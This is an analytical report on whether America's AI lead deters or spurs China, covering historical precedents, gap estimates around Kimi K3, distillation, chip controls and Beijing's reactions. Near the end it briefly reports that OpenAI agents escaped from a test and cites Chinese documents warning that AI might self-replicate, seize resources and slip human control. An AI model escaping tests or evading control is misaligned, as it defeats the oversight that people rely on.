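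The Soviet Union's wider lag supports the argument for pressure better than SDI does. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasised the country's economic stagnation and its isolation from the international production networks in which companies were developing new technology. By CIA estimates, defence took around 15 percent of Soviet output, compared with about six percent in America. Robert English replied in 2002 that decline did not determine how Soviet leaders responded. Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov had faced much the same problem and kept building weapons, while Gorbachev and his advisers had come to think differently about security.

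The two explanations are reasonably compatible. The lag made it much more expensive to go on competing, and Gorbachev was willing to consider stopping. Neither seems likely to have been enough alone. SDI heightened his fears for a time, but the treaty does not look like a concession he made because of it.

### America's policy of dissuasion and China's build-up

After the Soviet collapse, Washington made discouraging competitors an explicit aim. The Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001 listed dissuading future military competition among its four main goals. The National Security Strategy of 2002 promised forces strong enough to keep potential adversaries from "pursuing a military build-up in hopes of surpassing, or equaling" American power. It also argued that China, by seeking advanced weapons, was following an outdated path that would hold back its rise.

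China had been on that path for a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft and guided weapons destroyed much of an Iraqi army whose equipment was similar to China's. In 1993 China's leaders adopted a new strategy of preparing for local wars under high-technology conditions, a change that Taylor Fravel traces in *Active Defense* (2019). Russia sold China modern fighters and submarines.

Two crises then made the problem more urgent. In March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, which the PLA had few means of finding or hitting. In May 1999, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed a targeting error, but many in Beijing did not believe it. China's leaders sped up work on weapons that could exploit particular American weaknesses.

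By about 2010 China had a ballistic missile meant to hit aircraft carriers. By 2020 it had more warships than the United States, although American ships were larger on average and China had far fewer carriers. China took roughly twenty years to catch up near its own coast, and it still can't fight on the same scale as the United States on the other side of the world.

The announced policy did not cause China's build-up, which was already under way, but it clearly failed to stop it. A defender of the policy could point out that for many years China did not try to match America's global forces, and instead built cheaper weapons to keep them away from its coast. That may count as dissuading China from one kind of competition, but American carriers still had to stay further from Taiwan.

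The American lead may also explain only part of China's military buildup. China's economy was growing by around ten percent a year, and military spending stayed at roughly two percent of output. A country growing that fast, with a claim to Taiwan, would probably have built a modern army whatever America did. The lead probably had more influence on which weapons China chose, and the crises probably affected how urgently it wanted them.

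In 2014 the Pentagon tried to renew its advantage with the "Third Offset" strategy, which relied partly on autonomous systems. Chinese defence analysts followed it closely, and the PLA responded by putting more money into AI, according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). Once again, an American effort to stay ahead had helped draw China's attention to the technology in which America hoped to lead.

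### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game invented in China. More than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, at an event in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities banned live broadcasts of the match. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) recounts that observers described the event as a charm offensive by Google, which hoped to return to the Chinese market.

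On 20 July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts treat it as a response to AlphaGo. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the program's Go victories had played a part, and compared their effect to Sputnik's, according to a New York Times report relayed by Quartz. Ding found that Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak right after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

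But China's interest in AI was older than that. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces much of the plan to "Made in China 2025", an industrial policy from May 2015. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists a robotics plan dated 27 April 2016, only six weeks after the match, so officials must have begun work on it before the match. Ministries were also drafting a three-year AI programme that spring, according to *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* (roughly, "The Age of 'Weak AI Plus' Has Arrived", 2016), an article in a Chinese science magazine.

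The plan grew directly out of a project called "AI 2.0". Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) shows that by 1 September 2016 the science ministry had commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. Ke Jie's defeat came eight months later, so it could not have prompted the project, though Lee's earlier defeat could have. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, made the public case for the project and mentioned AlphaGo, but also cheap sensors, big data, corporate takeovers and the needs of Chinese cities and factories.

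Both kinds of testimony could be slanted, since advisers talking to a newspaper may prefer a dramatic story and an engineer seeking state funds would rather cite productivity than a game of Go. The dates suggest that AlphaGo led China to give AI more priority and perhaps to adopt the plan sooner, but that China would have had a plan of this kind anyway.

The evidence about China's armed forces is firmer. Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications with the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparable cases that the event did not affect. PLA publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo. More papers don't necessarily mean more weapons, but this comparison comes much closer to showing cause and effect than the sequence of government plans does.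 Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, the private company that built AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

In October 2016 the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI. Kania said in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* that the reports received more attention in China than in the United States because Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy. Some analysts saw similarities between the reports and the Chinese plan. The reports may well have influenced the plan's contents, but they did not start the work on it, because the Academy already had its commission when they came out.

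China's plan then alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication in 2017. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind.

China took about a year to catch up at Go, but catching up in AI as a whole has taken much longer. Tencent's program Fine Art won a major computer Go tournament in March 2017, although DeepMind did not compete. In 2018, China scored 17 points and the United States 33 on Ding's index of AI potential, a rough estimate based on hardware, data, research and companies.

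Something similar happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Chinese regulators proposed rules that AI companies could not realistically have met, including a requirement that all training data be true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was much softer. Singer and Sheehan see a recurring pattern in which Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens control when it feels strong. If they are right, a bigger American lead would tend to make China regulate its AI companies less.

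### Why one lead brought pressure and the others brought effort

The Soviet Union of the 1980s differed from the other followers mainly in what it could afford. It was already spending a crippling share of its output on defence, and its economy was barely growing. America in 1957 and China after 1991 could increase their efforts without much strain. The Soviet Union under Stalin was poor and devastated by war, but he could force the country to pay for one enormous project.

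Copying also helped a follower less when the technology kept improving. A copy of the Nagasaki bomb was still an effective weapon four years later, but computers improved so quickly that a faithful copy was out of date by the time it left the factory. Stolen designs did not give Soviet engineers the ability to make the next generation. Frontier models resemble computers in this respect, though copying one takes months rather than most of a decade.

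Lastly, Gorbachev stood to gain from holding back. Arms control could bring lower spending and better relations with the West, and under the 1987 treaty the Americans destroyed missiles too. Stalin had no comparable reason to forgo a bomb, since the Baruch Plan would have left him without one while the Americans still knew how to make theirs. In its 2002 strategy, the United States told China to stop building advanced weapons but did not offer to keep American carriers away from Taiwan.

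China's shortage of advanced chips today resembles the Soviet lag in electronics, but China's economy is far larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was, and it is closely tied to world trade. China therefore has the means to keep competing in most respects other than compute.

Five cases can't show how often a lead discourages a rival. They are famous partly because the follower reacted dramatically, and historians have little to write about when a country quietly decides not to compete. Such decisions do happen, as when the Soviet Union abandoned its Moon landing program. The five cases also aren't independent, since Chinese advisers interpreted AlphaGo with Sputnik in mind, and the PLA studied Ogarkov's ideas. They do rule out the claim that being ahead is enough to make a rival hold back. Conclusions about which conditions mattered in the 1980s are more speculative, because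 they rest on a single episode whose causes historians still dispute.

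## How large is the lead, and can China close it?

China has little reason to give up if it expects to catch up soon, so the effect of the American lead on Beijing depends on how large the lead is and how long it seems likely to last. Estimates made in 2026 put the lead at anywhere from a couple of weeks to twelve months, and much of the debate is about a single Chinese model.

### Kimi K3 and the case that China can catch up

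On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the parameters on 27 July.

K3 did best at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that people see and click. Arena, a company that shows people two models' answers and asks which they prefer, gave it a rating of 1,679. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,618. No Chinese model had led this ranking before, as The Decoder noted. Moonshot also published its own results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up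 to the US Frontier?*

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI companies and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that China had now caught up in frontier AI. It also reports that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more cautious, and thought K3 had cut the gap from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five.

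Other Chinese companies were also gaining. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measures the gap in performance as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, after a new release from DeepSeek, it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. China Daily is a state newspaper and tends to report good news about China, but its article also quoted Chinese experts on what the country still lacks.

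Some longer-term trends favour China too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, so a Chinese company can eventually match any given American model with far less compute.

China also has more electricity, and American companies get less out of their advantage in chips if they lack the power to run them. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, although the two were level in 2010. In 2025 it added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. American data centres used 4 to 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and could need 9 to 17 percent by 2030, while a new transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build. Many Americans don't want data centres nearby. New York has paused permits for the largest ones, and fourteen states are considering moratoriums.

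### The case that the lead will last

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Both countries' models improved greatly in those years. China looks like a fast follower, a competitor that copies the leader's advances quickly and cheaply but stays second.

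K3 also did much worse on some tests than on front-end coding. A week after its release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The best American models were able to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

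In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so it is still dangerous to a poorly defended company. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

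The gap was similar in mathematics. K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

Some of the doubters are Chinese. In January 2026, days after the AI company Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, its co-founder Tang Jie told a conference in Beijing that the gap with the United States might be widening. He said China's open-weight models had led people to think it was overtaking America, while most of the big American models remained closed. As a founder who wants more chips and funding, Tang has reason to stress how far behind he is, and he was speaking six months before K3. But K3 doesn't refute his point about closed models, which outsiders can't inspect. In October Tang told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and basic model architecture. Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a state research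 academy, added that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

Opinion had shifted again by late November. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. He cited export controls, domestic chips that were still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its abilities.

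### How analysts measure a gap in months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explained how it turns test scores into months. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the abilities of models and the difficulties of tasks by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

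DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. CAISI measures the lag in months by finding when American models were as good as DeepSeek's is now. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method in July to a model from Tang's company, now called Z.ai. GLM-5.2 came out in June and was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched a model from February, a lag of four months.

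The measured gap also depends on the date. In July 2025 Alibaba released a model that scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, roughly level with a Google model from that March, so the gap was four months. At the end of December the best Chinese models still scored about 145, and the gap had grown to nine months. Anyone who measures the gap just after a big Chinese release, as many people did in July 2026, will find it small.

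The same results can give different estimates of the lead. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI's trend data show the frontier rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. The estimates probably differ because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Small differences are hard to tell from chance, so this rule favours open-weight models.

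| Who | When | What they compared | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | American and Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |
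| Institute for Progress | August 2026 | Past trends | About 8 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | October 2026 | His own judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Outlook for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

IFP's eight-month estimate is based on past trends, so K3 hardly affects it. The estimates based on K3 are a poor guide to the lead in December, because American companies have released stronger models since July.

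### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lead depend most on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months. On a public test of high-school competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

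One reason for this pattern is that once several models get nearly everything right on the easier tests, those tests can't show which model is better. Another is that developers can train their models on public test questions, or on very similar ones, but not on tests they have never seen.

Percentages are especially misleading. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, based on Arena ratings (Rogelberg, 2026). Those ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing which answers people prefer. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3's 48-point win over Fable 5 in front-end coding means that people prefer K3's work only about 57 times out of 100.

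Most comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The two were about level, which suggests a gap of under two months. But Anthropic was already using the much stronger Mythos internally in February, so the commenter put the true gap at around six months. This is one person's rough estimate, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but internal models are the ones that matter for automating AI research.

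*Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (2026), gives a range of three to twelve months, which probably describes the lead better than any single figure. The private tests deserve more weight than the public ones, and they suggest a lag of roughly six to eight months for the Chinese models released before K3. For K3, the lag was probably shorter in everyday coding and longer in hacking and advanced mathematics.

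### How Moonshot trained K3, according to the White House

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science official, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said on X that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which switched between several ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to China, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Quartz (2026) reported. Moonshot and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond, according to the reporter Doina Chiacu.

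Kratsios was less definite about the chips than about the distillation. He did not say that Moonshot had trained K3 in Thailand, although the Institute for Progress later described his claim that way. American officials had made similar accusations before. In February, according to Deccan Herald, a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, and had probably distilled American models too.

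If Kratsios is right, Fable contributed to K3, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to learn from it. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have been learning from older American models for much longer. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 was the first sign that Chinese companies "might actually just be really good at developing models".

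To distil a model, a company sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This lets the company skip much of the expensive stage in which a model learns by trial and error. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead. The industry wants protection from copying, so its estimate may be high. IFP also points out that a small model learns less from a large one, so a shortage of chips limits what Chinese companies can gain by distillation.

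Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak results in hacking. A distilled model learns only from the answers it sees, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which is probably why its hacking skills would lag. If so, distillation narrows the gap in office work and programming but leaves it wide in abilities that interest spies and soldiers.

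Stealing a model's weights, or parameters, would be far more effective, because the thief gets the model itself rather than an imitation. IFP says that a well-resourced government could do this today and that AI companies can't prevent it. China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and the model would soon be out of date, like the Soviet copies of IBM's computers. The danger is greater if the stolen model can do AI research, because China could then use it to build successors.

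### Where China's compute comes from

IFP puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one. It cites only forthcoming work for this figure, but Kahl gives a similar ratio of seven to one, with roughly 70 percent of compute in the United States and roughly 10 percent in China. The advantage in making chips is much larger, between 50 and 100 to one, because the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chipmaking machines.

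The gap between those ratios exists because China doesn't rely on its own chips. IFP names four other sources:

- **Approved sales.** In December 2025 President Trump allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most advanced chip. In February, shipments were still waiting on the conditions attached to the approvals, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.
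- **Smuggling.** Restricted chips reach China through illegal resale.
- **Foundries.** Companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make chips that other firms design. Washington does not enforce rules that would stop them from supplying firms in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers.
- **Cloud access.** Chinese companies can legally rent the most powerful American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot only rented the GB300s in Thailand, it may not have broken any rule by using them.

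By IFP's ratios, China would have about 10 percent as much compute as the United States, but chips from its own factories would provide only 1 or 2 percent as much. Foreign chips would then supply 80 to 90 percent of China's compute. This estimate is crude, because it compares yearly chip production with compute in use, which includes older chips, but it fits other evidence. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told reporters that the reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed China's "massive shortfall" of domestic chips.

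A large advantage in compute gives a fairly small lead in time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a country with a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind. The measured lag is shorter, perhaps because of distillation. IFP thinks that stricter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 to one, but expects this to add only several months to the lead.

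Those months could still be valuable. The leading American companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers, so a follower with fewer chips can run fewer experiments as well as serve fewer customers.

### Did export controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These controls have clearly made AI development in China more expensive. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the first round of controls. If Chinese companies are smuggling in chips and renting others in Thailand, they evidently can't get enough good ones at home.

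It is harder to show that the controls caused the lead. IFP says they did, but Epoch AI's record of the gap starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show how far behind China would have been without them. American companies also had more money and a head start in large language models.

Chinese developers adapted to American restrictions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often programmers copied open-source language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy changes, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference was largest around chip controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

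This is only a correlation, and a fairly small one, since 0.143 amounts to one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, which would have drawn Chinese programmers to language models anyway. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software since at least 2015. Still, the controls probably had some effect, given the timing around several separate policy changes. As Jin and colleagues argue, a model that a company can download and run itself becomes more attractive when the company's access to foreign technology is uncertain.

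The controls have probably made compute scarce, which holds China back at the frontier, and encouraged Chinese companies to build cheap, efficient models that anyone can use. Some of those models are now very popular. In the 30 days to early October, programmers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more than any other model.

China is less self-reliant in hardware. If most of its compute still comes from foreign chips four years after the first export controls, it has not yet found a substitute for them.

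### Race or negotiate?

Some people who expect China to catch up want Washington to tighten its controls and race, while others draw the opposite conclusion. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would push for a ban on selling China an important type of chipmaking machine, and the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to verify their location to make them harder to smuggle. If foreign chips supply most of China's compute, such laws could have a quick effect. They would also give Beijing a stronger reason to replace those chips.

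The White House has not gone as far as some of these advocates would like. It accused Moonshot of theft but defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive wanted to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reported, though his company would profit from selling to China.

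The other conclusion, which IFP accepts along with the first, is that Washington should negotiate while it is still ahead. If the lead is going to shrink, it will never give Washington more leverage than it does now, and limits agreed today would still apply when Chinese models are as good as American ones.

A shrinking lead is a weaker basis for negotiation because Chinese leaders can also see it shrinking. If they believe Zhang's estimate of a two-to-three-month lead, they have reason to wait for better terms. They are more likely to make concessions now if they share Tang's fear that the gap is widening.

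## Does the lead worry Beijing?

Tang Jie's company competes with American ones, so he naturally worries about falling behind. A spy chief or a regulator may worry about something else. Chinese statements about American AI express four main worries: that China will fall behind, that the United States will use its AI to attack or coerce China, that Washington will cut off chips and models, and that an AI system will escape human control, most likely in America first.

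Each worry calls for a different response, so evidence that Beijing is anxious does not show that it is holding back.

| Worry | Would catching up cure it? | Obvious response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling behind | Yes | Spend more on AI |
| Attack or coercion with American AI | Only partly, because an equal can still attack | Better defences and a similar weapon |
| Losing access to chips and models | Only if China also made its own chips | Domestic chips and models |
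| A system out of control | No | Safety rules and talks with Washington |

### Anxiety in Chinese military journals

The most systematic evidence on whether Beijing worries about falling behind comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2024 Lancaster University study. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The study combined a reading of all the articles with software that counted how often each word appeared and identified the words next to "USA".

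Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. Chinese interest in the subject was low until 2015, then grew quickly after the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy and AlphaGo. The study concludes that American success became a main source of anxiety for Chinese strategists and sped up China's own plans.

Some of the writers were alarmed. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that a backward country ends up under the control of others, and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defense University thought an army could gradually catch up in vehicles or computer networks, but feared it might never catch up in AI, "because war may not give you time".

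The word counts measure how much attention these writers paid to America, not how much they feared it. The Pentagon publishes a lot about its plans, so even an unworried Chinese engineer would cite it often. The study doesn't count anxious articles, and its conclusion about anxiety is based on reading and quoting the articles. Searching titles for those two words also tends to find writers who are enthusiastic about military AI, and the articles are public writings, not the PLA's official position.

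Xiao found that PLA publications on AI rose after AlphaGo, which also suggests greater effort, though it doesn't show what anyone felt. A few writers in the Lancaster sample advised caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. They were worried about what AI would do to their own army, which would have been a reason to go slowly even if America had been behind.

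### How China reacted to Mythos

The Lancaster articles end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Mythos is a better test of how China reacts to the present lead, because Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations, but no Chinese companies, use it to find and repair flaws in their software.

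ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions from that month, describes the mood in the technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". Few commentators doubted the model's abilities, and an anonymous security researcher joked that half the people in the profession should jump into a river. A writer for the outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision not to release the model.

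Analysts at the Chinese branch of IDC, a consulting firm, were more worried. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Members of Glasswing could learn about those flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them unaided and stay exposed for longer. The analysts also thought the gap in security technology might widen. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, described a similar problem for AI developers. If companies stop selling their best models to the public, trailing rivals can't distil them and may not even be able to find out how they work.

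By the summer some people were describing Mythos as a weapon. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told a conference in Beijing on 24 June that it was a "cyber nuclear weapon" (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*). He said that American organisations could use it to scan China's systems for holes while China could not even see it, and he wanted a Chinese equivalent to provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". Zhou also had a commercial interest in the idea, because he used the speech, which Sina (2026) published under a heading calling for a "Chinese Mythos", to introduce two new 360 products, one that hunts for vulnerabilities and one that defends networks automatically.

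Officials may have shared Zhou's fear. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays an August Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources said that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. They also said officials were drafting possible sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Such leaks are hard to judge, especially a few weeks before a summit, when a government can benefit from letting the other side know that it feels threatened and is ready to retaliate.

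Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main intelligence service, made the clearest official statement on 13 September. In an article for the cyberspace regulator's journal, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not discuss China's own hacking.

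Chen listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ (2026) summarised in Chinese. He put political security first, because hostile forces could use AI to produce rumours and fake videos cheaply and in bulk. He then listed cyberattacks, spying and leaks, foreign technology controls, disruption to the way China governs its society, and changes in warfare. None of the six is an AI system escaping human control. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) draws the same contrast, saying that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

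Chen was worried about war before he wrote his article on Mythos. On 15 April he wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, about the use of AI to recognise targets and support decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, took this as a sign that the conflict had badly frightened Beijing.

In his September article, Chen called on China to mobilise the whole country's resources and rely on its own technology, according to David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He called AI the "main arena" of global technological competition, and wanted China to seize the initiative in it while building up its defences. A minister deterred by American AI might instead have advised his government to avoid provoking Washington.

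### The fear of being cut off

Chinese officials complain about American restrictions more openly than about American models. In July 2026, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce accused them of "politicizing and instrumentalising technology and trade". On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the cyberspace regulator, included "technology hegemony" among five AI risks. Guangming Online (2026), a state news site, quoted her as saying that certain countries used export controls to create supply-chain barriers. She also accused them of making up test reports to smear other countries' models, apparently a reference to evaluations like CAISI's.

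These are complaints as well as worries, and officials have an interest in blaming America. But China probably still gets most of its compute from foreign chips, so they also have good reason to worry.

Washington's power to stop the sale of Nvidia's chips comes from the companies that design chips and the allies that make the chipmaking machines. It would have that power even if the best model in the world were Chinese. If Beijing makes a concession to keep buying chips, it is responding to American leverage over its supply, and Bessent would be wrong to credit the quality of American models.

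Not everyone in China sounds worried about chips or falling behind. In an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li (2026) wrote that the gap at the frontier was steadily narrowing. He pointed to Kimi K3 and new models from DeepSeek and Tang's company, and reported that people in the industry now saw electricity, not chips, as the main limit on growth. His evidence was mostly benchmark scores, which tend to overstate the ability of Chinese models. The essay also came out on 23 September, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, when a display of confidence would have been useful.

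### Losing control, and the *Qiushi* essay

Chinese regulators were preparing for the risk that AI could escape human control well before Mythos. In a safety framework published in September 2024, they said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They added in a new version a year later that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

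Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. In response, *Qiushi*'s website published *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?* (2026), a commentary signed Zhong Yan. Zhong argued that more and more people now see loss of control as a real danger, and blamed America's market-led approach for giving too little attention to safety. Zhong also wrote that refusing to develop or use AI was by no means the answer.

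*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November with *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. Only one sentence in it describes how people might lose control of AI. In that sentence, Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

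This sentence ends a paragraph about dangers that cross borders, which also covers fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about other things, such as how few AI companies and models poor countries have. Qing also attacked "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

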